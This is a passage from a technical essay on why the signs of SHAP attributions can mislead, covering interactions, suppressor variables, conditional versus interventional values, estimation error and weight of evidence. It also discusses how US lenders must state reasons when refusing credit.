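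| B, then A | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0 | +0.6 |

A could be a drug that harms patients who take it alone and helps those who also take B. A doctor who read A's SHAP value of zero as "no effect" might stop prescribing A to a patient who takes both drugs. If "unknown" means that the patient doesn't take the drug, the predicted outcome would then fall from 0.6 to 0.2.

The sign of a SHAP value close to zero is no safer to interpret. A would get +0.05 if the output with both features were 0.7, and −0.05 if it were 0.5. In both cases, A lowers the output when it is added first and raises it when it is added second.

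### What interaction values recover

SHAP interaction values recover the missing information in this example. The interaction between A and B is their joint output minus their separate effects, or 0.6 − (−0.4) − 0.2 = 0.8. Each feature gets half of it. A's zero is therefore the sum of a main effect of −0.4 and an interaction share of +0.4, and B's 0.6 is the sum of 0.2 and 0.4. A reader can work out all four outputs from −0.4, 0.2 and 0.8.

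With more than two features, the interaction value of a pair is itself an average. Suppose the interaction between A and B is +0.8 while a third feature is unknown and −0.8 once it is known. The pair's interaction value is then zero, which hides the two opposing interactions just as a single feature's SHAP value can hide opposing effects.

Hiabu and colleagues proposed a decomposition with a separate term for every group of features. Adding the terms for all the groups within a set gives back the interventional value function for that set, so no contribution is lost. They conclude that, when features are correlated, a local explanation is meaningful only if it specifies all the interactions. That is too strong as a general rule, because a linear model has no interactions and its interventional SHAP values lose nothing.

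### Features that correct other features

Correlated features can also produce a surprising sign, even in a linear model. Let Y be the quantity we want to predict and C a disturbance. Both are normal with mean zero and the same variance. They are independent, so C alone carries no information about Y. An instrument measures their sum, G = Y + C, so the model G − C predicts Y perfectly.

Statisticians call C a suppressor variable because it removes unwanted variation from another feature. When G = 3 and C = 1, the model's output is 2. Its average output is 0.

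| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither known | 0 | 0 |
| Only G known | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Only C known | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Both known | 2 | 2 |
| SHAP value of G | +3 | +1.75 |
| SHAP value of C | −1 | +0.25 |

The interventional rule fills in the unknown feature with its overall average, which is 0. C therefore lowers the output by 1 whether it is added first (from 0 to −1) or second (from 3 to 2).

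Under the conditional rule, knowing one feature changes what we expect the other to be. Y and C vary equally, so on average C accounts for half of any measurement, and if we know only that G = 3, we expect C = 1.5. If we know only that C = 1, we expect G = 1, because Y averages zero. C therefore adds nothing when it comes first. When it comes second, it raises the expected output from 1.5 to 2. C's SHAP value is the average of these two contributions, 0 and 0.5, which is 0.25.

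Both signs are correct. The −1 means the output is lower with C at 1 than with C at its average. The +0.25 means the disturbance was smaller than expected from a measurement of 3, so more of the measurement must be due to Y. In general, C gets −C under the interventional rule and (Y − C)/4 under the conditional one, and these have opposite signs in a quarter of cases.

C and Y have no relationship, so neither sign describes one. The separate conditional contributions, 0 and 0.5, do show that C is useful only alongside G. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (2020) argues more generally that adding up such contributions loses information about which features are independent of the target once others are known.

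In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a two-class version of the problem. The first feature is the class (+1 or −1) plus noise, and the second, the suppressor, is only noise, correlated with the noise in the first. The best classifier subtracts a multiple of the suppressor, so the suppressor gets a nonzero interventional SHAP value whenever the correlation and its own value are nonzero. Its conditional SHAP value also depends on the first feature. Permutation importance, partial dependence plots, LIME and Integrated Gradients also assign importance to the suppressor. Looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't solve this, because a suppressor's coefficient can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

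Wilming and colleagues regard this as a failure because they count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. That definition seems too narrow. If the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads, the coins together determine the target even though neither is associated with it on its own.

For linear models, Haufe and others (2014) proposed a remedy that replaces each coefficient with the covariance between that feature and the model's output. In the example, this covariance is zero for C and positive for G. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea by fitting a linear model around a single case and transforming its coefficients in a similar way. On a benchmark with known answers, this reduced the credit that suppressors wrongly received. However, the covariance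 only shows which features vary with the output, so it can be zero for a feature the model uses, as it is for C.

Relying on a suppressor isn't necessarily a fault in the model either. *Feature salience* (2026) discusses image classifiers that use a watermark to remove unwanted variation, even though the watermark is unrelated to the class. "Correcting" such a model is unnecessary and could make its predictions worse. The danger is that a scientist using the attributions may report the suppressor as a cause, or that someone may try to change a prediction by changing a feature that can't affect the outcome.

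### A causal correction

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast against instructions. In their simplified model, glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where *C* is the carbohydrate in the breakfast (60 grams on average), *Y* is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest, and *U* is noise with a standard deviation of 10.

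Suppose the glucose reading is 140. The probability of diabetes is about 93% if the breakfast contained 60 grams of carbohydrate, but only 2% if it contained 100, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. High carbohydrate intake therefore tends to get a negative Shapley value, but this doesn't mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Eating more wouldn't even change the prediction, because another 10 grams would raise the glucose reading by 4 and the best model subtracts exactly 4 to correct for them.

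Breakfast size and diabetes both affect glucose, which makes glucose a collider, a variable with two or more causes. The two causes are independent in the population, but they become related among patients with the same glucose reading, an effect called collider bias. For example, a patient with a high reading and a small breakfast probably has diabetes.

The ordinary Shapley calculation here measures how much a feature *X*<sub>j</sub> changes the expected outcome when we have observed the features in *S*. Martin and Haufe replace the observation with an intervention:

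$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

Here *do*(*S*) means setting the features in *S* from outside, which cuts them off from their usual causes. The Shapley value is then the average of these differences, using the standard Shapley weights.

If someone sets a patient's glucose to 140, the reading is no longer evidence about diabetes or breakfast. Carbohydrate intake then gives no information about diabetes, so its cc-Shapley value is zero. But setting carbohydrate intake is equivalent to observing it, because nothing in the example causes it. The glucose reading can therefore still be corrected for breakfast, and the benefit of that correction counts toward glucose's cc-Shapley value.

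This method observes the feature under study without intervening on it. Glucose doesn't cause diabetes, so an intervention on glucose would give it no credit. An earlier method, do-Shapley, intervenes on both the feature and its context, and gives zero to both glucose and carbohydrate. Another, "causal Shapley values", explains the model's output instead of the outcome and still gives carbohydrate a negative role.

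cc-Shapley values need not add up to the prediction minus the baseline. For G = 3 and C = 1 in the earlier example, they are 1.75 for G and 0 for C, which leaves 0.25 of the output of 2 unassigned. This is exactly the conditional SHAP value of C.

Martin and Haufe first tested the method on 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features each. They compared the coefficient a feature has alone with the one it has in the context of a second feature. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it often changed the coefficient a lot, while intervening on it left the coefficient almost unchanged. They inferred the causal graph (the diagram of which variables affect which) from the data instead of giving the method the true one, which is possible for linear models with certain kinds of noise.

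The next test used simulated patients with three features: glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index. In this simulation, a higher body mass index goes with a higher risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values suggested the opposite. The contribution of body mass index without context was positive and had a weight of one third in the average, but negative contributions in the context of the two blood measurements outweighed it. With cc-Shapley, a high body mass index counted towards diabetes.

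The last test used real measurements of eight proteins with a known causal graph, and the task was to predict the level of one of them, PKA. Another protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with PKA on its own, but its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative. The cc-Shapley values kept the positive association.

These results show that the correction removes collider bias when the causal graph is right, but most users don't have a reliable causal graph. The results are weaker evidence that the attributions are correct, because they mostly compare the attributions with each feature's association on its own, which Martin and Haufe argue is an incomplete measure of importance. The method also assumes no hidden common causes and requires fitting two models for every feature and context, which quickly becomes impractical as features are added.

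cc-Shapley describes how features relate to the real outcome. It assigns carbohydrate a value of zero even though the diabetes model depends heavily on that feature, so an auditor who wants to know what the model uses needs another method.

### The case for each value function

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes the best case for that auditor to use interventional SHAP. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the same variables in the world. So to find out what an input does, we should change it without changing the distribution of the others, as the interventional rule does.

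Conditional SHAP, by contrast, can assign a nonzero value to a feature the model never uses, as it did with body mass index. Janzing and colleagues therefore warn against trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, had proposed such an improvement, extending Kernel SHAP to dependent features. They reported that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, repeats the warning for highly dependent features. But "wrong" means far from the conditional values, which Aas and colleagues treat as the true ones. Their experiments can show which method comes closer to those values, which Janzing and colleagues reject.

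The better argument for conditional SHAP is that the interventional rule uses impossible cases. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of a person in census data who has never married but whose relationship status is "husband". The model's output for such a person may be arbitrary, yet it can determine the sign of a real person's SHAP value. In the parcel example, northern parcels always go by road. The destination had a SHAP value of zero for a northern parcel because the model predicted −5 for the impossible northern parcel sent by sea. A prediction of −2 would have made the SHAP value +0.5, and a prediction of −8 would have made it −0.5, even with the same predictions for all real parcels.

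Researchers also disagree about whether crediting an unused feature is a mistake. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate. If a lender leaves ethnicity out of a model but the model still depends on it through postcodes, conditional SHAP can reveal that dependence. Chen and colleagues mention this use but add that an analyst could find such proxies more simply by checking correlations.

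*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) treats interventional and conditional SHAP values as valid explanations for different users and proposes an algorithm that combines them. Showing both seems sensible when their signs differ. An engineer checking the code for G − C needs the −1, because the model subtracts C. Someone who already has the measurement of 3 and then learns that C is 1 should raise their estimate of Y, as the +0.25 indicates. If the audience will see only one number and the question is about the model, the interventional value is usually the better choice, provided the model gives sensible outputs for the artificial cases.

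### Wrong estimates

All the SHAP values above are exact, so any misunderstanding comes from how people read them. But software often returns estimates, and an estimate can have the wrong sign. Marques-Silva and colleagues use different symbols for exact SHAP scores and the estimates that the SHAP tool produces. The distinction matters because more computation can correct a noisy estimate but can't change what an exact value means.

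Sampling error is more likely to give a SHAP value the wrong sign when the feature's contributions have opposite signs in different orders. In the first example, with an output of 0.7 when both features are known, A contributes −0.4 in one order and +0.5 in the other, so its SHAP value is +0.05. An estimate from five random orders has the wrong sign half the time, and it takes about 220 orders to reduce this to 5%. Sampling each order together with its reverse gives exactly +0.05 from a single pair. The SHAP library's permutation method does this, and the result is exact for any model without interactions among three or more features.

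Conditional SHAP has another source of error, the estimate of how the features depend on each other. In the example with G and C, the true correlation is 0.71. If an analyst gets the variances right but estimates the correlation as 0.50, the SHAP value of C changes from +0.25 to −0.12. Sampling more feature orderings wouldn't help, because the error is in the value function.

Fast approximations for neural networks can also get signs systematically wrong. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested several attribution methods on a network with hand-set weights, so each pixel's effect was known. The network counted the pixels of several colours and gave each colour a probability of being the most common. A colour's own pixels raised its probability, pixels of the other foreground colours lowered it, and the background had no effect.

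One of the methods, DeepSHAP, builds on DeepLIFT's way of passing contributions backwards through a network. The overlap between its attributions and the known answer was measured with an F1 score, which combines how much of the attribution fell on the right pixels with how much of the right area it covered. The pass mark was 0.5. DeepSHAP passed when signs were ignored, so it located the pixels that mattered, but it failed on both positive and negative pixels when they were scored separately. Neighbouring pixels with similar colours often had attributions of opposite sign.

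These look like approximation errors. Replacing a background pixel with one of the target colour raises the target's probability whatever the rest of the image contains, so the exact SHAP value of every such pixel must be positive when the baseline is an all-background image. A different baseline could be partly responsible, as it was for Integrated Gradients, which failed the test with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour. The result shows that a method can identify important features well but the direction of their effects poorly. It comes from a 2023 study of a small artificial network, so it doesn't show how often DeepSHAP gets signs wrong in trained models.

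An analyst who finds an unexpected sign can start by repeating the calculation with new samples. If the sign changes, the estimate is too noisy to determine it. If the sign stays the same, the approximation may still be biased, as with DeepSHAP, so the analyst should next compare it with a different method or an exact calculation on a few groups of features. It makes sense to look for an explanation in the interactions, the baseline or the value function only after these checks.

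### Correct values that look wrong

In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) show how difficult it can be to tell these explanations apart. They tested five audio models that answer questions about recordings. They created ten-second scenes from known sounds and asked yes-or-no questions about whether a sound occurred, how often it occurred, or in what order sounds came. They divided each recording into 20 windows, silenced windows in turn, and attributed the model's "yes" logit minus its "no" logit to the windows.

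They expected the target sound (the one the question was about) to have mostly positive attributions when the correct answer was yes and mostly negative ones when it was no. Overall, positive attribution outweighed negative attribution whether the correct answer was yes or no. The table shows the target's share of positive attribution minus its share of negative attribution.

| Question | Correct answer | Model answered correctly | Model answered incorrectly |
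|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sound occur? | Yes | +0.420 | +0.098 |
| Order of sounds | Yes | +0.166 | −0.026 |
| Order of sounds | No | −0.051 | +0.112 |

Ordering questions were the main exception, where the figure was slightly negative when the model correctly answered no. For counting questions whose answer was no, the figure was slightly positive, at +0.019, and only two of the five models had the expected sign. Questions about a sound that didn't occur have no target to measure.

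Morais and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the models can find the relevant sounds but often fail to use them properly. That may be true, but the signs of the SHAP values alone are weak evidence for it. In the ordering questions, the attribution is positive whenever the model answered yes and negative whenever it answered no, whether or not the answer was correct. SHAP divides up the model's own output, so its signs need not follow the correct answer.

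The figure could also be positive with exact SHAP values when a model wrongly denied that a sound occurred. Four of the five models tended to answer no, presumably even more so for a silent recording. The target sound may have moved the output towards yes, but not far enough to change the answer. Interactions make the sign harder to interpret for ordering questions. The sound of a dog may make "the dog came before the door" more plausible on its own, but less plausible when the input also includes an earlier door slam.

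The study is also unclear about what a positive sign means. According to the main text, Morais and colleagues reversed the signs when a model answered no, so that positive attribution always supported the model's answer. According to the appendix, which contains these figures, they did not. If the main text is right, the +0.098 means that the sound supported the model's mistaken answer that it was absent.

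Sampling noise is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern. The attributions for each question use only four or five permutations, so many individual signs may be wrong, but random errors should largely cancel over thousands of questions. Morais and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only from averages. They haven't measured how much the estimates vary between runs, which they could do by repeating the calculation for a few hundred questions with many more permutations.

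## When an attribution can be stated as a reason for or against a class

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan and says their payment record counted against them. The bank could mean that the record is evidence that this person won't repay, that it gave them a lower score than other applicants, or that the bank would have approved the loan if the record had been different. One of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

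At this bank, 80% of past borrowers repaid, and the model uses a single feature, the number of late payments:

| Late payments | Share of repayers | Share of defaulters | Predicted probability of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 4.2% | 98% |
| One | 33% | 20% | 87% |
| Two or more | 4% | 75.8% | 17% |

The bank approves anyone with a repayment probability of at least 90%, so it refuses an applicant with one late payment. Having exactly one late payment is more common among people who repay than among people who default, so this record is evidence of repayment and raises the probability from 80% to 87%. Its SHAP value is still −0.50, because the applicant's log-odds are 1.89 and the average is 2.39. The record counted against the applicant in the comparison with others, and with no late payments the applicant would have got the loan, but the record wasn't evidence of default.

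Each claim needs something that a SHAP value alone doesn't provide:

- A claim about evidence needs to know how common the feature value is in each class, which takes data on real outcomes.
- A claim about a comparison needs a named comparison group and output scale, since a different choice of either can reverse the sign.
- A claim about what would change the decision needs another run of the model with the feature changed, because the sign doesn't show the direction of effect.

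Logicians would add that a reason should belong to a minimal set of features that guarantees the decision, which is a different requirement again.

### Weight of evidence

In symbols, the weight of evidence that an observation *x* gives for the class *Y* = 1 is

$$W(x) = \ln\frac{P(x \mid Y=1)}{P(x \mid Y=0)}$$

For one late payment, the weight in favour of repayment is ln(0.33/0.20) = +0.50. By Bayes' theorem, adding the weight to the log-odds before the observation gives the log-odds after it:

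$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} + W(x)$$

Before the bank looks at the record, the odds of repayment are 4 to 1. A weight of 0.50 multiplies them by 1.65, to 6.6 to 1, or a probability of 87%. A weight of zero means that the observation is equally common in both classes, so it doesn't change the odds. The weight doesn't depend on how common the classes are. If only half of borrowers repaid, one late payment would still have a weight of +0.50, as long as the shares within each class stayed the same.

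In naive Bayes, the weights of the features add up:

$$\text{log-odds}(x) = \ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} + \sum_i w_i\,W_i(x_i)$$

In ordinary naive Bayes, every multiplier *w*<sub>i</sub> is 1. Lemaire and colleagues use multipliers between 0 and 1, which come from averaging many naive Bayes models with different subsets of features.

The interventional SHAP value is the weight minus its average, as in the employment example, because learning a feature's value replaces its average weight with the actual one. The change is the same whichever other features are known, so every order gives the same contribution:

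$$\phi_i = w_i\big(W_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[W_i]\big)$$

(Lemaire and colleagues write down the conditional value function, but then average each unknown feature over the whole population, which makes the result interventional.)

At the bank, the average weight is +1.00. About half of all borrowers have no late payments, and a clean record has a weight of +2.71. One late payment has a weight of +0.50, so it is evidence in favour, but its attribution is 0.50 − 1.00 = −0.50.

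The average weight depends on how common the classes are, even though the individual weights don't. It is +1.75 among the bank's repayers and −2.02 among its defaulters. Sudjianto and Burakov note that both averages are Kullback-Leibler divergences (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions), with a minus sign on the defaulters' figure. These divergences are never negative, so the repayers' average can't fall below zero and the defaulters' can't rise above it. The population average is a mixture of the two, and it is usually positive for a common outcome and negative for a rare one. Default is rare, so a model of default tends to give positive SHAP values to observations that carry no information about default. At this bank, such an observation would get +1.00 for default.

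Lemaire and colleagues explain that the two measures differ because they average different quantities. The weight of evidence compares the applicant with the 80% probability assigned before anyone looks at the record. SHAP, applied to log-odds, compares the applicant with the average log-odds of 2.39, or a probability of 91.6%. If we apply SHAP to the probability instead, the baseline is 80% and the SHAP value is +0.07, which has the same sign as the weight of evidence. On the probability scale, the two signs always agree in a model with one feature and accurate probabilities, but they can differ when the model has more features.

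The paper calls the two methods "very close". That's fair for one feature compared across many people, because the measures differ only by a constant and so rank the people in the same order. But the constant can reverse the sign, and each feature has its own constant, so the two measures can disagree about which feature matters most for a given person.

Whether the weight or the SHAP value is the better reason depends on the question. A loan officer who wants to know whether a single late payment is a warning sign should look at the weight, and the answer is no. An applicant who asks why the bank refused them and not others gets a better answer from the SHAP value. Their record was weaker evidence of repayment than the average record, and this bank requires strong evidence. The weight alone can't explain the refusal, because the model's only feature favours repayment. It is a mistake to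 describe the SHAP value as evidence, as in "your record suggests that you won't repay".

### Evidence given the rest of the record

Weights of evidence add up in this way only if the features are independent within each class. If two fields in a credit file record the same missed payment, naive Bayes counts it twice.

Sudjianto and Burakov propose to measure what a characteristic adds once the rest of the record is known. This is the conditional weight of evidence:

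$$W_j = \ln\frac{P(x_j \mid \text{default and } r)}{P(x_j \mid \text{no default and } r)}$$

where *x*<sub>j</sub> is the applicant's value for characteristic *j* and *r* is the rest of the record. It equals the log-odds given the full record minus the log-odds given the record without *j*. A positive weight points towards default, so it is bad news for the applicant. Suppose that 10% of applicants with a certain record default, and that learning about one applicant's credit cards raises the figure to 20%. The odds rise by a factor of 2.25, and the cards have a conditional weight of ln 2.25 = 0.81.

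A test of this idea used simulated credit records, for which the true weights could be calculated. Using less than 20% of one's card limits had an average weight of −1.71 when considered alone, which is strong evidence against default. Given the rest of the record, the weight averaged only −0.49 for people with established credit files and −0.12 for people with young ones, because other characteristics already provided much of the same information.

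The age of the credit file can even be a reason for a class in some cases and against it in others. Among applicants who used more than half of their limits, files younger than four years had an average conditional weight of −0.45, and older files had an average of +0.25. Where this characteristic mattered, the traditional weight had the right sign in only 28% of cases. The traditional weight can therefore miss such a reversal, but Sudjianto and Burakov deliberately built this one into the simulation, so the result doesn't measure how often that happens in real lending.

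In practice, a lender has to estimate the risk without the characteristic. It can train a second model on the remaining characteristics to predict either the outcomes or the full model's probabilities. Predicting the probabilities was more accurate in the simulation, with typical errors of 0.09 to 0.18 in log-odds, compared with 0.15 to 0.21 for predicting the outcomes, but it relies on the full model being right.

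A lender also usually sees outcomes only for the people it accepted. If it has screened out most heavy card users, the accepted borrowers with otherwise similar records are mostly light users, so heavy use stands out more. Calculating the weights for the accepted population raised refused applicants' weights by an average of 0.54 for credit cards and 0.74 for past-due accounts.

Conditional weights don't add up to the total evidence. When two fields record the same missed payment, removing either one loses no information, so each has a conditional weight of zero. A lender that chose its reasons by conditional weight would never mention the missed payment. When two characteristics are informative only in combination, each one's weight includes all the evidence the pair provides, so the weights add up to more than the total. In the simulation, the weights summed to noticeably less than the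 total for 75% to 81% of refused applicants, and to noticeably more for 15% to 21%.

Applying the Shapley formula to the evidence solves this problem, because the shares sum to the total. Sudjianto and Burakov prove that a model's own Shapley values give the same division under three conditions:

1. The model's probabilities are the true ones.
2. The value function is the conditional one.
3. The averaging is done on probabilities, which are converted to log-odds afterwards.

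Although these conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, they show how far the usual calculation is from measuring evidence. SHAP applied to log-odds doesn't meet the third, and interventional SHAP doesn't meet the second either.

Even a correct division of the evidence can credit a characteristic for what it indicates about other characteristics. When Sudjianto and Burakov removed instalment debt from the formula that generated the defaults, its conditional weight became exactly zero, but its average share of the evidence for refused applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116. Instalment debt was still a sign of financial stress, but it added almost nothing to what a lender could learn from the rest of the record.

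### Why this outcome and not another

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), by Elizabeth Kumar and three colleagues, argues that Shapley values aren't naturally suited to any of three purposes that people want explanations to serve. These purposes, taken from the legal scholars Selbst and Barocas, are to respect the dignity of the person affected, to help them get a different result, and to let others judge whether the model's rules are justified.

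People usually want to know why one thing happened and not another. This is a central finding of a review by Tim Miller, who credits the idea to the philosopher Peter Lipton. SHAP values fit this pattern because they explain why an output differs from the average output. Elizabeth Kumar and her colleagues object that the average may not be an output anyone could get. In the late-payment model, for example, the average log-odds correspond to a probability of 91.6%, but the model only ever predicts 98%, 87% or 17%.

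They also object to averaging over orders. Each marginal contribution is a separate contrast between knowing a feature and not knowing it, and people select the contrasts that matter instead of averaging them all. Lipton's example is a beetle whose wings grow unusually long if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. Temperature is the better explanation because the wings couldn't have grown without it, whereas either mutation could have replaced the other.

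Dividing the result additively sometimes reflects this preference, so Kumar and her colleagues go too far in calling the two "fundamentally at odds". Measured from a beetle with neither mutation at an ordinary temperature, a beetle with both mutations gets 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so temperature does come first. But if the beetle has only one mutation, temperature and the mutation get 1/2 each, and temperature no longer comes first.

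The averaging matters most to someone who wants a different result. Suppose an applicant has a low income and a poor payment history, and we compare them with an approved applicant who does well on both. One bank requires both to be good, and another requires only one. At both banks, the output is 0 for our applicant and 1 for the approved one, and the Shapley values are −0.5 for income and −0.5 for history. The applicant therefore can't tell from the attributions whether they need to improve both or just one.

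A contrast with a baseline is still legitimate. "Your payment record lowered your log-odds of repayment by 0.50 compared with the average applicant" is true, and it answers a question that refused applicants ask. The objection to the average can be met simply by comparing the applicant with real people chosen for the purpose, a remedy the paper attributes to Merrick and Taly (2019). Kumar and her colleagues make an exception for narrow settings in which the values have a clear interpretation, and a comparison with a named group is a good candidate for that exception. However, the comparison explains a difference between scores, so an applicant who wants advice still needs someone to run the model with changed inputs.

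### What US lenders have to tell a refused applicant

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing Regulation B govern these explanations. A lender must either give a refused applicant its reasons or tell them of their right to ask for them. Section 1002.9(b) of Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones, so a lender can't simply state that the applicant's score was too low or that they didn't meet its internal standards.

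In its official interpretation of the regulation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau says that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

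The requirement to name factors actually scored is an argument for interventional SHAP values, since conditional ones can be nonzero for a feature the model never uses. The rules don't prescribe SHAP or any other formula. Sudjianto and Burakov report that accepted ways of selecting reasons include comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants.

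On a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each characteristic, the interventional SHAP value of a characteristic is the applicant's points for it minus the average for all applicants. US practice already accepts this kind of comparison with a baseline as a way to choose reasons, and it lets lenders choose the baseline.

The CFPB used to be more explicit about complex models. In a 2022 circular, it told lenders not to use complex algorithms if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it added that lenders can't rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons don't match the real ones. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

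Lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, because withdrawing a circular doesn't repeal the regulation behind it. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July, but none of the three main changes is about stating reasons. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), they concern policies that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group, statements that discourage people from applying, and special-purpose credit programmes.

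The trade-press column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, with much the same message as Circular 2022-03. Because the numbers are so similar, Liput may have confused the two. Either way, the duty the column describes exists under Regulation B.

Some states go further. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data an AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This would help an applicant whose file wrongly shows a late payment. But a list of all the data doesn't show which items mattered, so it can only supplement the principal reasons.

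### Comparing refused applicants with approved ones

Sudjianto and Burakov also tested how much the choice of baseline affects the reasons. They trained a boosted-tree model on simulated credit records and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. As the baseline they used applicants who had only just passed, with log-odds of default no more than 0.3 below the cutoff. The method has four steps:

1. Pair a refused applicant with one who passed.
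2. Starting from the passing record, swap in the refused applicant's characteristics one group at a time, and note how much each swap changes the log-odds of default.
3. Average each group's change over all orders of swapping.
4. Repeat for 50 passing applicants and average the results.

The group with the largest positive average is the leading candidate reason for the refusal.

Grouping matters because some fields depend on one another. Card utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only one of the three creates an impossible record. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore swap all three at once. A lender can't get the same result by adding up the three fields' ordinary SHAP values, because a group's Shapley value generally differs from that sum.

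Kumar and her colleagues show that listing a feature twice changes the attributions under conditional SHAP. In the first loan example, income had a SHAP value of 0.30 and debt had 0.20. If the data also include the same debt in another currency, income gets 0.33 and each debt column gets 0.08. Debt is no less important to the model, but each debt column now has less than half of debt's original value.

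Past-due accounts were the leading candidate reason for 57% of refused applicants, and revolving credit (mainly credit cards) for 26%. The trained model and the true risk formula gave the same leading reason for 93% of applicants. Changing the comparison group had a much larger effect. The leading reason changed for 32% when Sudjianto and Burakov chose the 50 passing applicants for their similarity to the refused applicant instead of at random from the passing band.

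They describe one applicant in detail, chosen because the change was unusually large. This person has an account 90 or more days past due and uses 53% of their card limits:

| Characteristic | Compared with random passing applicants | Compared with similar passing applicants | True conditional weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-due accounts | +1.87 | +0.61 | +2.01 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 | +1.05 |
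| Age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

The random group also uses 53% of its limits on average, so card use explains almost none of the difference from that group. Everyone in the similar group has had a past-due account, but that group uses only 27% of its limits on average, so past-due accounts explain less of the difference and card use explains more.

Both allocations correctly account for the difference in scores, but neither shows which comparison is right. Sudjianto and Burakov leave that choice to the lender as a matter of policy. The random group seems better for explaining what was wrong with the application, because a group chosen for its similarity will tend to share the applicant's main problem and so hide it. The similar group is more useful for showing how comparable people passed. The lender should choose a group before seeing the results, or it could pick the comparison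 that gives the most convenient reason.

A large value for revolving credit also doesn't show whether the notice should say "high utilisation", "high balance" or "low limit". This applicant's balance was about twice that of the similar group and the limit was about the same, which suggests "high utilisation". The method keeps each group of fields intact, but nobody checked whether the swapped records were plausible as a whole. The values describe the model's score, which isn't the same as evidence about default. For example, revolving credit has a value of −0.07 against the random group, but given the rest of the record it is clear evidence of higher risk.

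Sudjianto and Burakov also applied the method to 9,443 real records of home-equity borrowers. Past-due accounts and revolving credit were the leading candidate reasons for 71% of the applicants refused under a cutoff the researchers imposed. The dataset contains no real refusal notices, so the researchers couldn't compare these reasons with the ones lenders gave.

### Putting the sign into words

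The same applicant shows how a reason based only on the sign of a SHAP value can be wrong. Their oldest account is 294 months old, while the oldest accounts in the random group average 81 months. Yet the age of the file raised their predicted risk by 0.40 relative to that group, because the simulated formula assigns lower risk to a younger file when card use is high.

A notice could list "length of credit history" as a reason, and the official interpretation allows the lender to give no further explanation. Most readers would assume that the history was too short. A template that turned every adverse value for this characteristic into "your credit history is too short" would state that mistaken assumption explicitly. A language model given only the feature's name and the sign could do the same, since short histories are the usual problem. To state the reason correctly, the writer needs the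 applicant's value, the comparison group's value and the model's output for a shorter history.

The user studies that Kumar and her colleagues cite give little reason to expect readers to catch such errors. Kaur and others (2020) found that many of the data scientists they observed and surveyed misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Passi and Jackson (2018) watched managers judge a model useful because its most important features matched their business intuition. When some features didn't match, a data scientist told them that such models use "a lot of complex math". Weerts and others (2019) found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

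These studies are several years old and looked at plots and ranked lists, so they don't show how people read written reasons. But the problem can be harder to notice in a sentence than in a plot. "Your credit history counted against you" sounds reasonable, but it doesn't say whether the history was too short or too long. An accurate version would be "your oldest account is older than those of most applicants who narrowly passed, and at your level of card use our model treats that as a higher risk". Because that sounds odd, a lender that had to write it would have good reason to check the model before sending the notice.
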